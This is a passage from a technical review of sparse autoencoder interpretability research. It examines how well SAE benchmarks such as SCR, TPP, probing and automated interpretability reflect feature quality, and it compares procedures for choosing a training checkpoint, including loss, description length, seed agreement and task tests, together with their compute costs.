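| SCR, 100 removed | −0.15 | −0.34 |
| SCR, 500 removed | −0.64 | −0.42 |
| TPP, 10 latents removed | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP, 100 removed | +0.46 | −0.57 |
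| TPP, 500 removed | +0.60 | −0.49 |

Sparse probing correlates reasonably well with GT-MCC, and the correlation rises to +0.87 with combinations of features and k = 16. Surprisingly, probing agrees better with the accuracy of the decoder directions than with the accuracy of firing, even though a probe uses only the firing. Chanin explains that the probe learns its own threshold for each latent, so weak activations in the wrong places have little effect on it. Probing might therefore fail to penalise latents that fire too often in a run where L0 drifts upwards.

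Probing accuracy also saturates. At k = 16, nearly every trained SAE identified single features with more than 99% accuracy, although GT-MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, so a score like this can't rank good checkpoints. Saturation is less of a problem on real language models because accuracy at k = 1 is still far from perfect.

SCR looks reasonable at its standard setting, which removes 10 latents, but its correlation with GT-MCC is −0.31 with 50 removed and even lower with 500. Even at the standard setting, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher on SCR than a perfect SAE that Chanin built from the true features and their true activations. The batch size used to train the test's probes also affects the correlation. With a single seed, it was 0.79 at the default batch size of 16 and 0.54 at 64, across a set that included the perfect SAE and the damaged ones.

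TPP at its standard setting has almost no correlation with GT-MCC. As a control, Chanin ran it on rare features for which the SAEs probably had no latents. A good test's scores should not correlate with GT-MCC on these features, but the correlations were stronger than for features the SAEs did cover (+0.42 with 10 latents removed and +0.75 with 100). He suspects that TPP scores reflect some kind of mixing between features.

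The correlations may partly reflect sparsity instead of quality. GT-MCC tends to rise with L0, while GT-F1 tends to fall. Any score that increased with L0 would therefore correlate positively with GT-MCC and negatively with GT-F1. TPP shows this pattern with 100 or 500 latents removed. The checkpoints of a BatchTopK run all have about the same L0, so a correlation due to L0 would not help in choosing between them.

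To see whether the results depend on the synthetic data, Chanin changed how often features occur and how much their strength varies. The correlation between SCR at its standard setting and GT-MCC ranged from +0.90 to −0.10, a swing he considers too large to be noise from the choice of tasks. But each correlation comes from only five trained SAEs. The correlation between two unrelated rankings of five items has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the swing is weaker evidence than it seems.

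### The assumption that later is better

One of Chanin's five properties of a good score is that it rises throughout training. If a score falls, he concludes that it is responding to something other than quality. This is a natural assumption in an audit of benchmarks, but it is circular as evidence about checkpoints because it presupposes that later checkpoints are better. If researchers discard every score that falls during training, the remaining scores will favour late checkpoints whether or not those checkpoints are better.

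The synthetic results avoid this circularity because they don't depend on training time. For SCR with 50 or more latents removed, they support Chanin's conclusion. SAEs with more accurate features scored lower, so we would expect the score to fall during training if the features were improving.

They don't support it for SCR at the standard setting of 10. There the correlation with GT-MCC was +0.65, yet the score fell in both of Chanin's BatchTopK runs on Gemma. If the correlation also held on Gemma, the fall would mean the features were getting worse. The perfect SAE's low score is a good reason to distrust SCR even at this setting, but it doesn't explain why the score fell.

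The evidence on TPP with 500 latents removed is also unclear. TPP fell in all four long runs. Its correlation of +0.60 with GT-MCC would suggest that the SAEs' directions got worse during training, but its correlation of −0.49 with GT-F1 would suggest improvement, and both correlations could be side effects of L0. The synthetic results therefore give little reason to trust TPP, but they don't show on their own that its fall during training is misleading.

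Chanin also writes that the falling scores imply an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. But the SAE with random weights scored near zero, which contradicts that claim, at least when 10 latents are removed.

The tests may be partly right about what changes. Feature splitting, which Karvonen and colleagues suggest as the reason wider SAEs have lower SCR, could also increase during training. It wouldn't make the latents less accurate, but it would make it harder to remove a concept by switching off ten of them.

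### Automated interpretability on untrained language models

The synthetic test does not cover the automated interpretability score. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested the score another way in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, by applying it to SAEs trained on language models with random weights. If the score measures how well an SAE reveals what a language model has learned, it should be much lower for a model that has learned nothing.

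They used the Pythia models, which have from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared five versions of each:

- the ordinary trained model
- the model as it was before its first training step
- a model with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
- the same, but with the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input) left in place
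- a control in which the trained model receives a new random vector for every token, so that even repeated words look different

For each SAE, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters wrote descriptions of 100 latents. In the main test, called fuzzing, the model then read texts with some tokens marked and judged whether the marked tokens activate the latent. Heap and colleagues report the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the model ranks a correctly marked text above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

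For the largest Pythia model, the curves for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, and the control was near chance. In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored relatively low, but the gap between them and the trained versions narrowed as the models got larger. The overall pattern was similar when Heap and colleagues trained some of the SAEs on ten times as much data, or used different widths and levels of sparsity.

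Their examples suggest why. In one untrained model, a latent fires on the word "trainers" whether it refers to tennis coaches, training equipment or running shoes. Even with random weights, a language model's activations carry information about the current token, so an SAE can find latents for single words. It is easy to describe these latents and predict when they will fire, even though the language model has learned nothing about what the words mean.

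To separate such latents from more abstract ones, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation is spread over different tokens:

H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

pₜ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token t, across the examples used to describe the latent. A latent that fires only on "trainers" has an entropy H of 0, and one that fires equally on eight different tokens has an entropy of log 8. Entropy increased in later layers of the trained models and tended to be lower in the randomised models. Only trained models had latents with both high entropy and high interpretability scores. High entropy alone does not indicate quality, since the control had the highest entropy and its latents made no sense.

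This experiment shows that an SAE can get a high automated interpretability score by finding latents for individual words. A checkpoint with many such latents could score higher than one with more abstract latents that are harder to describe. The experiment doesn't directly show that automated interpretability ranks checkpoints wrongly, because all the checkpoints of an SAE run are trained on the same language model.

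Two smaller comparisons by Heap and colleagues, both on Pythia-1B, are closer to checkpoint selection. In the first, SAEs trained on 1 million tokens had clearly worse explained variance and loss recovered than SAEs trained on 1 billion. Their automated interpretability scores were much lower in later layers but only slightly lower in the earliest ones. The second tested a very small SAE, with only twice as many latents as the layer has dimensions and four active at a time. It differed clearly from the standard SAEs in reconstruction but not in automated interpretability. In both comparisons, the loss was more sensitive to these problems than the interpretability score was.

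Bricken and colleagues, however, had found that automated interpretability distinguished trained from random one-layer models, and Karvonen, Wright and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more structure from a trained chess model than from a random one. Heap and colleagues reply that the gap between trained and random models was also wider in their own small models, and that board games differ from language, where rare words already correspond to rare concepts. They claim only that the average score may fail to show whether SAEs learn more from trained models, though their paper's original title, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, was much broader.

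### SAEs with frozen random parts

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* keeps the trained language model and randomises part of the SAE instead. Korznikov and colleagues trained three restricted versions of each SAE. The first has fixed random decoder directions. The second, called soft-frozen, can adjust its decoder directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The third has a fixed random encoder and learns only its thresholds and decoder. If the scores measure learned features, a fully trained SAE should score much better than all three.

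The table gives the averages of three training seeds for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with an L0 of 160.

| Score | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.852 | 0.785 | 0.570 | 0.475 |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.721 | 0.659 | 0.692 | 0.638 |
| Sparse probing, k = 5 | 0.849 | 0.723 | 0.797 | 0.731 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.720 | 0.728 | 0.554 | 0.641 |

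No single baseline does well on every score. The paper's summary says that the baselines match fully trained SAEs, but it takes the best baseline for each score. The soft-frozen SAE matches fully trained SAEs on RAVEL but not on probing, and the frozen decoder does the reverse. Across the models and layers tested, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing at k = 1, 20 of 30 on RAVEL, and all 30 on explained variance.

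Freezing the decoder is also a weak test of automated interpretability and probing, because the encoder can still learn. Freezing the encoder is a stronger test, and it lowers the automated interpretability scores. Only about 30% of the frozen encoder's latents scored above 0.7, on a version of the test where guessing gives 0.5. The fully trained SAE averaged 0.90. On probing, the frozen encoder scored 0.638, close to the 0.65 that Karvonen and colleagues got from single entries of the activation vector on the same layer.

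The soft-frozen result is harder to dismiss, because that SAE nearly matches the fully trained one on automated interpretability and RAVEL. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that there is practically no chance that any random starting direction lies within the permitted distance of a given feature. However, a latent can be useful without matching a feature completely. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a component of 0.6 along a learned feature, whereas two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The soft-frozen decoder is therefore much less random than its name suggests. When they raised the required similarity to 0.95, the possible learned component fell to about 0.31 and the RAVEL score fell to 0.681, still close to the fully trained SAE's 0.720.

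They chose this baseline after seeing how little an ordinary JumpReLU SAE changes early in training. After 5% of training, it already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, but most of its decoder directions were still close to their random starting points. Good reconstruction at an early checkpoint therefore doesn't prove that the SAE has learned the right directions.

Korznikov and colleagues also answer the objection that SAEs might represent concepts with groups of latents, so that tests of single latents miss what training adds. They reply that people label and steer latents one at a time, and that trained SAEs have only a modest advantage even when a probe can use five latents. But in the table, the advantage over the best baseline is larger with five latents (0.052) than with one (0.029). By Chanin's thresholds for single runs, the five-latent difference is clear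 and the one-latent difference is within the noise. This fits the objection better than the reply, and suggests that a five-latent probe is the more sensitive test of what an SAE has learned.

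## Procedures for selecting a checkpoint

The four main ways to choose among a run's saved checkpoints are to take the last one, take the one with the lowest held-out loss, compare direct scores among those with nearly the lowest loss, or test them on the task the SAE is for. Direct scores take far more resources to compute than the loss, and comparing many noisy scores will often select a checkpoint that scored best by luck.

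### The last checkpoint

Taking the last checkpoint requires no extra measurements, and many people do it without considering an alternative. The SAELens tutorial configuration, for example, saves only the last one. According to *Training SAEs*, another version of the same guide, setting `n_checkpoints` above 0 makes the program save snapshots along with statistics on the latents' sparsity. Checkpoints take little storage. An SAE of the size Chanin used, with 32,768 latents for activation vectors with 2,304 entries, has about 151 million weights. At 32-bit precision it takes up 0.6 GB, so 28 checkpoints take about 17 GB.

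This choice assumes that the run went well until the end and that the final steps minimised the right objective. Both assumptions are usually reasonable when data are plentiful and the SAE sees each activation once. *Exploring Task Performance with Interpretable Models via Sparse Auto-Encoders* (2025) reports a run of this kind on 12.3 billion tokens and evaluates the SAE by reconstruction error, L0 and how well descriptions of the latents hold up on new text. In vision, Pach and colleagues trained every SAE for a fixed 100,000 steps.

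The last checkpoint is a bad choice if the loss spiked shortly before the end, for example after dead latents were repaired. It can also be bad because the run was too short. SAELens recommends at least 2 billion tokens for the original JumpReLU loss and suggests changing the settings if L0 isn't falling by the end. An earlier checkpoint is unlikely to help in that case, so the remedy is to train again.

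### The lowest held-out loss

Minimum-loss selection takes three steps:

1. Before training, set aside activations from texts or images that the SAE will never see.
2. After training, compute every checkpoint's combined loss on these activations, using the final λ and the same scaling throughout.
3. Keep the checkpoint with the lowest loss, after checking its L0 and its number of dead latents.

Using the same activations for every checkpoint makes the comparison more precise, because an unusually difficult sample raises all the losses together. SAELens saves BatchTopK SAEs as JumpReLU SAEs, so their L0 on new text can differ from k. It makes sense to measure their loss in the JumpReLU form, since that is the form people will use.

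The procedure is most useful when the SAE is trained on the same data many times. In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) trained SAEs on MNIST, a small dataset of handwritten digits, typically for more than 1,000 epochs. They stopped when the reconstruction loss on test images was no longer improving, or earlier if an SAE began to overfit. Cunningham and colleagues made only one to three passes over 5 to 50 million activations. In a single-pass run, the procedure will usually return the last checkpoint or one close to it.

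*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) splits images into training, validation and test sets, as is usual. Its SAE has 8,192 latents and an L1 penalty, and its main measure of reconstruction quality is explained variance. Explained variance does not include the sparsity penalty, so if L0 is still falling late in a run, choosing a checkpoint by this measure could favor an earlier one that reconstructs better only because more latents are active.

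Even a correctly computed loss can't show whether a small improvement came from a new feature or from absorption. Choosing a checkpoint by its loss means assuming that the difference doesn't matter.

### A loss tolerance followed by a direct score

A compromise is to use the loss to exclude poor checkpoints and a direct score to choose among the rest:

1. Compute the held-out loss of every checkpoint and find the minimum.
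2. Keep the checkpoints whose loss is within a set tolerance of the minimum, such as 1%.
3. Drop any whose L0 or number of dead latents differs much from the others.
4. Score the remaining checkpoints on one set of latents and texts.
5. Score the winner and the minimum-loss checkpoint again on different latents and texts. Keep the winner only if it is still clearly ahead.

The tolerance sets the minimum reconstruction quality that score-based selection needs, but it has no natural value. A tolerance of 1% would match Anthropic's threshold for changing its training method. L0 can still differ a lot between SAEs with such similar losses, so the third step is necessary.

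A strict tolerance can exclude the checkpoint the procedure is meant to find. In the earlier example with two features at λ = 0.1, the faithful dictionary has a loss about 17% higher than the absorbing one, so a tolerance of 1% would reject it. In an SAE with thousands of features, one case of absorption changes the total loss very little. But if many features are absorbed over the same period, earlier checkpoints could still fall outside the tolerance.

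The procedure also assumes that the score measures something the loss doesn't. *My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs* ranks five training choices by L0 and loss recovered, but cautions that these measures don't necessarily show how interpretable or useful an SAE is. Direct scores of interpretability or usefulness have their own faults. Automated interpretability can give high scores to latents for single words, and probing ignores the decoder.

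### Picking the best of 28 by chance

The highest of several noisy scores is usually too high. Suppose 28 checkpoints all have a true automated interpretability score of 0.840, and someone scores each of them once. When Chanin repeatedly scored a public Gemma SAE, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.004. The highest of 28 independent values from a normal distribution is on average 2.01 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring checkpoint will score about 0.848, which is 0.008 above its true score.

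The remedy is to select the checkpoint using one set of latents and texts and report its result on another. The table shows invented numbers for three of the 28 checkpoints, all with a loss within 1% of the lowest.

| Checkpoint | Held-out loss | Score used for selection | Score on new latents and texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion tokens | 0.2016 | 0.848 | 0.839 |
| 1.4 billion tokens | 0.2007 | 0.842 | 0.842 |
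| 1.5 billion tokens (last) | 0.2000 | 0.838 | 0.841 |

The first checkpoint scored 0.010 higher than the last one during selection but 0.002 lower on the new sample, so the person choosing should keep the last checkpoint, which has the lowest loss. The new comparison is noisy too, and a difference between two single scores must be at least about 0.016 to be reliable.

The second sample needs different latents as well as different texts. If the 1,000 latents in the first sample happened to include many that were easy to describe at one checkpoint, that checkpoint would probably score best again on the same latents. But within each sample, it helps to score latents with the same index numbers at every checkpoint. Training usually changes a latent gradually, so this compares earlier and later versions of the same latents.

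Choosing the highest score can still help a little if the checkpoints really differ. If their true scores have a standard deviation of σ_true and the test adds noise with a standard deviation of σ_noise, the real share of the winner's expected lead over the average is:

real share = σ_true² / (σ_true² + σ_noise²)

With a σ_true of 0.002 and a σ_noise of 0.004, 20% of the best checkpoint's apparent lead over the average is real. The best of 28 checkpoints would appear to be about 0.009 above the average but would really be about 0.002 above it. Averaging several scores per checkpoint reduces the noise and increases the share of the lead that is real.

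A new sample corrects for luck but not for a biased score. If a score overestimates the interpretability of latents that respond to single words, it will do so on the new sample too. Evaluating the selected checkpoint with a different measure gives some protection against this.

### Description length

Ayonrinde and colleagues propose a criterion that doesn't need a language model as a judge. They treat an SAE as a way of compressing activations. To send an activation vector to someone who already has the decoder, we only need to send which latents are active and how strongly. Among the SAEs that reconstruct the activations well enough, the minimum description length principle selects the one that needs the fewest bits to send this information.

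If an SAE has D latents, naming an active one takes log₂ D bits. Sending its strength takes another B bits, where B depends on how coarsely we can round the number. A rough upper limit on the description length (DL) of one token's activations is therefore:

DL = L0 × (B + log₂ D)

Ayonrinde and colleagues compare three ways of describing GPT-2's activations, with B set to 7.

| Description | Active values | Bits per token |
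|---|---|---|
| Public SAE with 25,000 latents | 65 | 1,405 |
| Original activation vector | 768 | 5,376 |
| One latent for every possible 128-token text | 1 | 2,006 |

The paper gives 13,993 bits for the last row, but it multiplies B by log₂ D where the formula adds them. The public SAE still has the shortest description, but by a much smaller margin than the paper reports. It also explains only 93% of the variance, while the other two descriptions are lossless. The example shows that description length can rule out the extremely wide SAE that sparsity and reconstruction alone would favour.

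The full procedure is similar to selection with a loss tolerance. The researcher sets a maximum loss, trains several SAEs that meet it, and rounds the activations as coarsely as the tolerance allows. The researcher then calculates each SAE's description length from how often each latent takes each value, and keeps the SAE with the shortest description. On MNIST, Ayonrinde and colleagues used a maximum squared error of 0.015 and about 5 bits per active latent. Very wide, sparse SAEs learned latents that resembled whole digits, and narrow, dense ones learned small fragments. The SAE with the shortest description learned pen strokes that could appear in several digits. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one small dataset, and the researchers judged the latents by looking at them.

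Researchers have used description length to compare SAEs with different widths and levels of sparsity, but nobody appears to have used it to choose between the checkpoints of one run. Problems are likely because all the checkpoints have the same number of latents, D, so at a fixed B the rough formula depends only on L0. For a BatchTopK SAE with 32,768 latents and k = 100, the formula gives 2,200 bits at every checkpoint.

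The more exact calculation does vary, but it can favor checkpoints with more dead latents. If all 32,768 latents fire equally often, specifying which are active takes about 980 bits per token. If half are dead and the rest fire twice as often, it takes about 880. The checkpoint with more dead latents would therefore have the shorter description, and only the limit on the loss could exclude it.

Description length also gives mixed results on combined latents. For a latent that is either on or off and fires with probability p, the cost per input is:

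H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The table compares separate latents for two features, A and B, with a dictionary that has a latent for A and B together.

| Features | Separate latents | With a combined latent |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated, each present on 10% of inputs | L0 0.20, 0.938 bits | L0 0.19, 0.954 bits |
| A on 30% of inputs, B on 10% and only with A | L0 0.40, 1.350 bits | L0 0.30, 1.191 bits |

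In the first case, the combined latent lowers L0 but lengthens the description, so choosing the shortest description avoids an unnecessary latent. In the second case, the earlier example of absorption, the absorbing dictionary has the shorter description. Ayonrinde and colleagues describe a code that would reverse this result by sending B's value only when A is active. The faithful dictionary then needs 1.157 bits. Without such a code, choosing the shortest description does not protect against absorption.

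### Agreement between training seeds

Another criterion is whether a second run finds the same latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. Ghosh and colleagues later used their test for a shared latent, which has a similarity threshold of 0.7, to identify strong matches.

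Two SAEs with 32,768 latents trained on Pythia-160M shared only 42% of their latents. SAEs with about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Even with nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in any one had no match in the other eight.

Keeping only the latents that SAEs share would discard some that people can interpret. Paulo and Belrose found that latents shared by more SAEs had higher automated interpretability scores on average, but many unshared latents also scored well. One unshared latent fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. The latent paired with it in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and fired on characters inside longer words.

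In *Position*, Song and colleagues measure agreement without a threshold by applying the GT-MCC calculation to two trained SAEs, which gives the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC). The measure seems to reflect meaning. When the researchers asked a language model to compare the written descriptions of paired latents on a scale from 1 to 10, pairs with a similarity above about 0.58 averaged 8.28, while pairs below about 0.11 averaged 1.71.

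One could train an SAE from two different seeds and keep the checkpoint at which the two runs agree most. Nobody appears to have done this, although the necessary measurements exist. Song and colleagues tracked PW-MCC, a measure of this agreement, through training for seven SAE designs on Pythia-160M and found that it rose steadily. For BatchTopK it was still rising after 250,000 steps. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap between seeds after longer training. On this evidence, selecting by agreement would usually pick the last checkpoint, as selecting by loss does, but would require at least twice the training compute.

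Song and colleagues used PW-MCC to choose between training configurations. For each design, they tried several settings and kept the one whose finished SAEs agreed most across three runs. This is probably a better use of the measure, because agreement, unlike reconstruction, gets worse if k is much too high.

The two groups disagree about which designs are most reproducible. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap for L1 SAEs than for TopK SAEs on GPT-2, while Song and colleagues found the highest agreement for TopK and BatchTopK on Pythia. They used different language models and measures, and Song and colleagues had chosen each design's settings for high agreement. Choosing a design on this basis would therefore be risky.

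Low agreement between runs can also be misleading. In one synthetic experiment, Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on data with 80 true features. The SAEs recovered the features well, with a GT-MCC of 0.95, but the agreement between them was only 0.77. When there are more latents than features, several latents can match the same feature about equally well, and different runs end up with different ones.

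### The intended task

Gao and colleagues say the goal of SAEs is to find features that are useful for applications. Someone with a specific application can test checkpoints on it directly. To detect toxic language, they would use one set of labelled texts to choose a latent at each checkpoint, compare the checkpoints on a second set, and report the selected checkpoint's accuracy on a third. For steering, they would compare the checkpoints using the language model's answers to one set of instructions, then confirm the result on another set.

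This procedure doesn't require a general theory of interpretability, but it assumes that the test examples resemble those the SAE will process later. It also provides little information about the thousands of latents that play no part in the task, so a checkpoint that is good for detecting toxic language may be no better than neighbouring checkpoints for anything else.

Luck is an even bigger problem here, because the search covers latents as well as checkpoints. If 32,768 latents each classified 100 examples at random, the best would still be right about 70% of the time. A small labelled set can therefore make a useless latent look promising, and reusing that set for the final report would hide the mistake.

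Someone who wants to discover concepts that nobody has named yet can't test checkpoints on the task. The best substitute is probably to sample latents from across the whole SAE and either have people read them or score them with automated interpretability.

### The cost of scoring

Scoring checkpoints can easily take more compute than training the SAE. In Chanin's audit, training took 84 GPU-hours, while running six tests on 244 snapshots took 500 to 650, six to eight times as many. That is roughly 2 to 2.7 GPU-hours per snapshot.

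The time and money required depend heavily on the test. Sparse probing, SCR, TPP and RAVEL each take 20 to 40 minutes per SAE. The sae-probes test takes 5 to 15 minutes once the program has stored the language model's activations. Most of the time in automated interpretability is spent waiting for an outside language model, and Chanin spent about $30 on 20 rounds of scoring. The estimates below apply these figures to one of his long runs, which took about 12 GPU-hours to train.

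| Tests | 28 checkpoints | Five checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| All six | 57–75 GPU-hours | 10–13 GPU-hours |
| sae-probes only | 2.3–7 GPU-hours | 25–75 GPU-minutes |
| Automated interpretability only | About $42 in fees | About $8 in fees |

Scoring all 28 checkpoints on all six tests would take about as much computing time as training five or six more SAEs of the same size. For an ordinary single-pass run, training extra SAEs to try a different L0 or width would probably be more useful. Using the loss to narrow the list to five checkpoints and then running sae-probes takes at most about a tenth as much computing time as training.

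Running all six tests is easier to justify when many people will use the same SAE. If a laboratory plans to publish an SAE and have people label thousands of its latents, a poor choice of checkpoint wastes the labelers' work as well as the laboratory's. Scoring also adds proportionally less compute to a long training run, because the compute a test needs doesn't grow with the number of training tokens. At Chanin's training speed, a run of 8 billion tokens would take about 64 GPU-hours, and scoring five checkpoints on all six tests would add 16% to 21%.

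Scoring is also worthwhile when you have a specific reason to expect the features to get worse late in training. For example, training might end with a stage that uses a different loss, such as fine-tuning on the language model's predictions, or you might be training a wide ReLU SAE, where absorption may increase with more data. In such cases, a targeted test on a few checkpoints from before and after the expected change is more informative than a full set of scores for every checkpoint.
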